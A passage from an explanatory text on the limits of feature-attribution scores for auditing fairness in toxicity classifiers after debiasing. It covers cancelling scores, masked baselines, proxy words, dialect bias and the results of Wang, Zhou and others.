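where both error rates are for comments with the term. A classifier with an FPR of 30% and an FNR of 10% is right about 78% of these comments if 40% are toxic, and about 72% if 10% are. One with an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 40% gets 78% and 87%. The two are equally accurate on the first site, and the second classifier is 15 points better on the other. The calculation assumes that only the toxic share changes, so a move from forum posts to news articles still needs a new test set.

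## Can attribution fall while unfair behaviour remains?

Attribution can fall while unfair behaviour remains. An attribution score compares a text with only one altered version of it, and only for words chosen in advance, so it can miss unfair treatment that involves other words or would appear with other alterations. The risk is greater when debiasing targets the score itself, because training can then lower the score without much change in how the classifier treats real comments.

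### Scores that cancel

Suppose an auditor scores "gay" in 50 harmless comments. In 10 short comments the word raises the predicted probability of toxicity from 0.2 to 0.6, and in 40 long ones it lowers the probability by 0.1. The average score is (10 × 0.4 − 40 × 0.1)/50 = 0, but with a threshold of 0.5 the classifier still flags all 10 short comments. The average absolute score is 0.16, which shows that the classifier relies on the word but not in which direction. Separate averages for short and long comments, 0.4 and −0.1, would show both the reliance and its direction.

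A signed average of attribution scores can be near zero because positive and negative scores cancel out. A penalty on squared scores guards against this on the training texts. Debiasing methods that change the data or the network's representations lack this safeguard, so a signed average near zero after using them is weaker evidence that the classifier relies little on identity terms.

### A poor comparison text

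A classifier might give "I am gay" a probability of 0.6, whether or not "gay" is masked, and give "I am straight" 0.2. Occlusion would then give "gay" a score of zero, even though replacing it with "straight" changes the output by 0.4. Integrated gradients and Shapley values would also be zero if their baseline is the masked sentence, because only that word differs and completeness makes its score equal the difference between the two outputs.

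An occlusion penalty could accidentally lower attribution while leaving the unfair behaviour in place. Suppose the model originally gives the real sentence a probability of 0.6 and the masked sentence 0.3, so "gay" scores 0.3. The same weights determine both outputs, so training can remove this score either by lowering the output for the real sentence or by raising the output for the masked one. Real posts don't contain mask tokens, and the ordinary training loss doesn't include masked sentences, so raising their output doesn't directly reduce accuracy. An auditor can check for this by recording the masked sentence's output before and after debiasing, rather than only the attribution score.

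Using BERT to replace a removed word can also hide that word's effect, because BERT often restores the original. If it does so nine times in ten, a word that adds 0.4 to the predicted probability gets an attribution score of only 0.04.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a more general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It covers methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. Here, these properties mean that if a model adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input's score depends only on its own effect. For flexible models such as ordinary neural networks, no rule based on these scores can guarantee better results than random guessing about whether a model's output is sensitive to a feature. A random guess that answers "sensitive" with probability *q* is right with probability *q* for sensitive models and 1 −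 *q* for insensitive ones. A feature can score zero whether the model ignores it or responds strongly to it.

This theorem describes the worst case, so it doesn't show that such failures are common in toxicity classifiers. Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on eight standard datasets, but these contained tables and images, not text. In ordinary BERT, integrated gradients had a fairness correlation of 0.45 for race, which is clearly better than guessing. Still, the theorem means that a zero score isn't proof of fair behaviour. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest defining the question precisely, then running the model repeatedly on inputs that answer it. To test for unequal treatment of groups, this means swapping the group named in the input and recording the output.

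### Reliance on unlisted words

A classifier can stop using a listed word and get the same information from another. Suppose the logit of "Muslim families met at the mosque" starts at −2, "Muslim" adds 1.5 and "mosque" adds 0.5, which gives a probability of 0.5. After debiasing, "Muslim" adds nothing and "mosque" adds 2. The listed word's attribution has fallen from 1.5 to zero, but the probability is still 0.5. Swapping "Muslim" for "Christian" would not reveal the problem either, because neither word now has any effect. An auditor would also have to replace "mosque" with "church", which lowers the probability to 0.12 if "church" has no effect.

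Reliance doesn't always move in this way. On Gab, a penalty on "muslim" and related words also lowered the rank of "mosques", which was not on the list of penalised words.

Brandl and colleagues provide evidence that group differences can survive the removal of the listed words. They trained RoBERTa to predict which of five medical jobs a person has from a short biography. One version replaced gendered pronouns, titles and personal names with neutral substitutes, so the original words could have no attribution. A new classifier trained on that network's representations still identified gender correctly 65.4% of the time, compared with 93.2% after ordinary training. The gap in F1 between men and women was 4.2 points, compared with 2.0 after ordinary training. Removing the words did not close the gap, though the increase could be chance because there were only 1,000 test biographies.

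The same replacement worked far better when gendered words caused most of the errors. In an artificial training set where every nurse was a woman and every surgeon a man, ordinary training gave an F1 of 0 for male nurses and 14.8 for female surgeons. Neutral wording raised these scores to 61.5 and 69.1. Reducing reliance on listed words therefore improves fairness more when those words caused more of the unfairness.

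Wang and colleagues scored or penalised only five pronouns, but measured unfairness with the full list of gender words. Using the incomplete list did little harm.

This result is reassuring for gender, where a few pronouns are very common and often appear alongside other gendered words. Race and religion have no comparable set of pronouns. Even for gender, the result may depend on the test. In the template experiment by Attanasio and colleagues, the SOC penalty lost its benefit when "woman" and "women" were missing from its list. Wang and colleagues also swapped only words on the full list, so their experiment can't detect reliance on words outside it.

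### Unfairness without an identity term

Unfair treatment can also depend on how people write rather than which groups they mention. Zhou and colleagues tried to stop a toxicity classifier from treating features of African American English as signs of abuse. They used the same kind of ensemble as for swear words, with a simple classifier that was given only the estimated dialect of each tweet. The false positive rate on tweets in African American English fell only from 16.8% to 16.1%.

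They also ran their classifiers on 12,000 tweets by people who had reported their own race. The table gives the percentage of these tweets that the classifiers flagged, with false positive rates on tweets containing identity terms for comparison.

| Training | Harmless tweets with identity terms | Tweets by white authors | Tweets by African American authors | Gap between authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
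| Ordinary | 10.24 | 7.24 | 12.61 | 5.37 |
| Dialect ensemble | – | 7.50 | 12.55 | 5.06 |
| Hard tweets only | 6.26 | 6.36 | 11.67 | 5.31 |
| Relabelled tweets | – | 6.93 | 10.60 | 3.67 |

Training on hard tweets cut false positives on identity terms by more than a third but left the gap between the two groups of authors almost unchanged. An audit limited to identity terms would have shown a clear improvement. These authors' tweets have no toxicity labels, so the gap measures unfairness only if both groups write toxic tweets equally often, as Zhou and colleagues assume.

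Correcting the training labels reduced the gap most. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-3, a language model, to rewrite toxic-labelled tweets from African American English into the variety of English more common among white Americans. If a classifier judged the rewritten tweet harmless, they relabelled the original as harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels. They present the method as a demonstration and warn against using it in practice.

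Some unfairness isn't linked to particular words. In their review of explanation methods, Balkır and colleagues give the example of differential privacy, a way of training models that protects personal data but lowers accuracy more for underrepresented groups. They also compare the usual check for whether a model uses identity terms with "fairness through unawareness", the idea that a system is fair if it doesn't know which group a person belongs to. Critics object that other features can carry the same information, and this applies equally to a model that merely ignores a list of words.

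### Why a training target becomes weaker evidence

In a classifier trained without a penalty on attribution, a low attribution score for an identity term usually means that the classifier makes little use of the term. Training with the penalty favours any change that lowers the score, whether or not it makes the predictions fairer, so a low score can then have other explanations.

Suppose half of a large set of classifiers are unfair and, without a penalty, 80% of the fair ones and 10% of the unfair ones have low scores. The probability that a low-scoring classifier is fair is then 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or 89%. Now suppose that, with a penalty, all the fair ones and 90% of the unfair ones have low scores. If half are still unfair, the probability falls to 1/(1 + 0.9), or 53%, barely above the 50% we would assume without the score. The penalty may also have made some classifiers fairer, but we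 can no longer tell which from the score.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, found this problem with a different training target. They trained text classifiers against an adversary that tried to predict the writer's demographic attributes from the classifiers' representations. The adversary's accuracy fell to chance during training, but a new classifier trained afterwards on the same representations predicted the attributes much more accurately, so they still contained this information. This happened with several tasks, attributes and datasets.

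*You shouldn't trust me* (Dimanov and colleagues, 2020) and related work also showed that a developer can deliberately train a model to show low attribution to a sensitive feature while it stays biased.

### Scores on penalised classifiers

Wang and colleagues measured how much less informative attribution scores become when the attribution penalty is sincerely meant to reduce bias. They recalculated the fairness correlation (the correlation between a comment's attribution score and its individual unfairness) for BERT classifiers trained with various attribution penalties for race, and compared the results with those for ordinary BERT.

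Both versions of occlusion still tracked individual unfairness, as did the L2 scores for the gradient, input times gradient and DeepLift. For some combinations of penalty and scoring method, the correlation even rose. Attention scores became much less useful, especially when the penalty used attention. Integrated gradients, including its L2 version, became less useful after penalties based on gradients. The correlations for the mean gradient and DeepLift scores barely changed, but they were already only 0.06 in ordinary BERT.

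These results seem to conflict with those of Dimanov and colleagues. Wang and colleagues think this is because the earlier paper examined only the size of the attribution scores, not how the scores relate to measures of fairness. An example shows how both findings can be true.

| Comment | Score before penalty | Score after penalty | Change from a swap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
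| B | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Every attribution score falls by 90%, but the classifier is as unfair as before, and the correlation between scores and unfairness is 1 both before and after the penalty. An auditor who looks for large scores would wrongly conclude that the penalty had worked, though one who ranks the comments by score would still find the most unfair prediction first.

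Wang and colleagues chose the penalty strengths that gave the best balance between accuracy and individual unfairness on validation comments. This makes the test easier than it might be, because it favours penalties that worked and tends to exclude the most worrying failures, where attribution falls but individual unfairness stays high. The results therefore support using occlusion to audit a classifier debiased in good faith, but they are not evidence that occlusion would expose a developer who wanted to hide a bias.

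### Choosing the fairest classifier

Attribution is less useful for deciding which of several classifiers is fairest. Wang and colleagues tested this with seven versions of each fine-tuned model, one ordinary and six debiased by conventional methods, and with four prompts for each language model. They ranked the versions by average absolute attribution to identity terms on validation comments from Civil Comments (500 for race, 500 for gender and 200 for religion). They compared this ranking with a ranking by average individual unfairness on the test comments. As a baseline, they ranked the versions by individual unfairness on the same validation comments.

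Gradient L2 gave high rank correlations for race and religion on BERT, and so did occlusion for gender and religion on Qwen3-4B. But no attribution method consistently matched the baseline, which ranked the prompts for the language models perfectly and was also best at putting the fairest version first. The baseline had an advantage because it measures on one sample exactly what the test measures on another, which is also a reason to use it.

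Neither approach predicted group disparities better than chance, perhaps because the validation sets were too small. If 500 comments divide evenly between two groups and 72% are harmless, each group has 180 harmless comments. With a false positive rate of 10%, the gap in that rate between the groups has a standard error of 3.2 percentage points. Most of the BERT versions differ from one another by less than that. A developer needs a much larger labelled sample to choose the classifier with the smallest gap.

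Attribution scores can work within one classifier but fail when comparing two. Suppose a swap changes the output by 0.1 times the attribution score in one classifier and by 0.5 times the score in another. Within each classifier, the scores perfectly rank the comments by how much a swap changes the output. But if the average scores are 2 and 1, the second classifier looks fairer, although a swap changes its output by 0.5 on average, against 0.2 for the first.

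Gradient scores can differ in scale even between networks that behave identically. Doubling a network's embeddings and halving the weights that process them leaves its outputs unchanged but halves the gradients with respect to the embeddings. Occlusion avoids this problem because it depends only on outputs, but it can still rank classifiers wrongly. Training on copies of the texts with identity terms swapped may remove the effect of a swap and leave the average occlusion score unchanged.

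### Auditing after debiasing

An auditor should use a different attribution method from the one in the penalty, preferably one based on another principle. Integrated gradients is a poor check on a penalty based on input times gradient, because both depend on gradients. Occlusion is a good check on a penalty on attention or gradients, and gradient L2 is a good check on a penalty on occlusion. Attribution scores are more useful for finding suspicious predictions than for certifying that a classifier is fair.

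Substitution tests should accompany both the penalty and the audit because they measure unequal treatment directly. They miss some unfair behaviour, so an audit also needs error rates on real comments.

| Fault | Occlusion on listed terms | Swapping listed terms | Error rates on real comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| The masked text scores as high as the real one | Misses it | Finds it | Find it |
| The classifier uses "mosque" instead of "Muslim" | Misses it | Misses it | Find it, if labels show which group each comment is about |
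| The classifier penalises a dialect | Misses it | Misses it | Find it, if the dialect is known |
| Every group's name raises the score equally | Finds it | Misses it | Find it, if comments without identity terms are included |

If developers adjust a classifier until it passes a test, it may still behave unfairly. Nejadgholi and colleagues examined a toxicity classifier whose developers had optimised it for a competition score that included performance on comments about particular groups, yet it still treated praise of some groups as a sign of toxicity. An auditor should therefore keep some sentence templates, identity terms and labelled comments from the developers until they have chosen the penalty and its strength.
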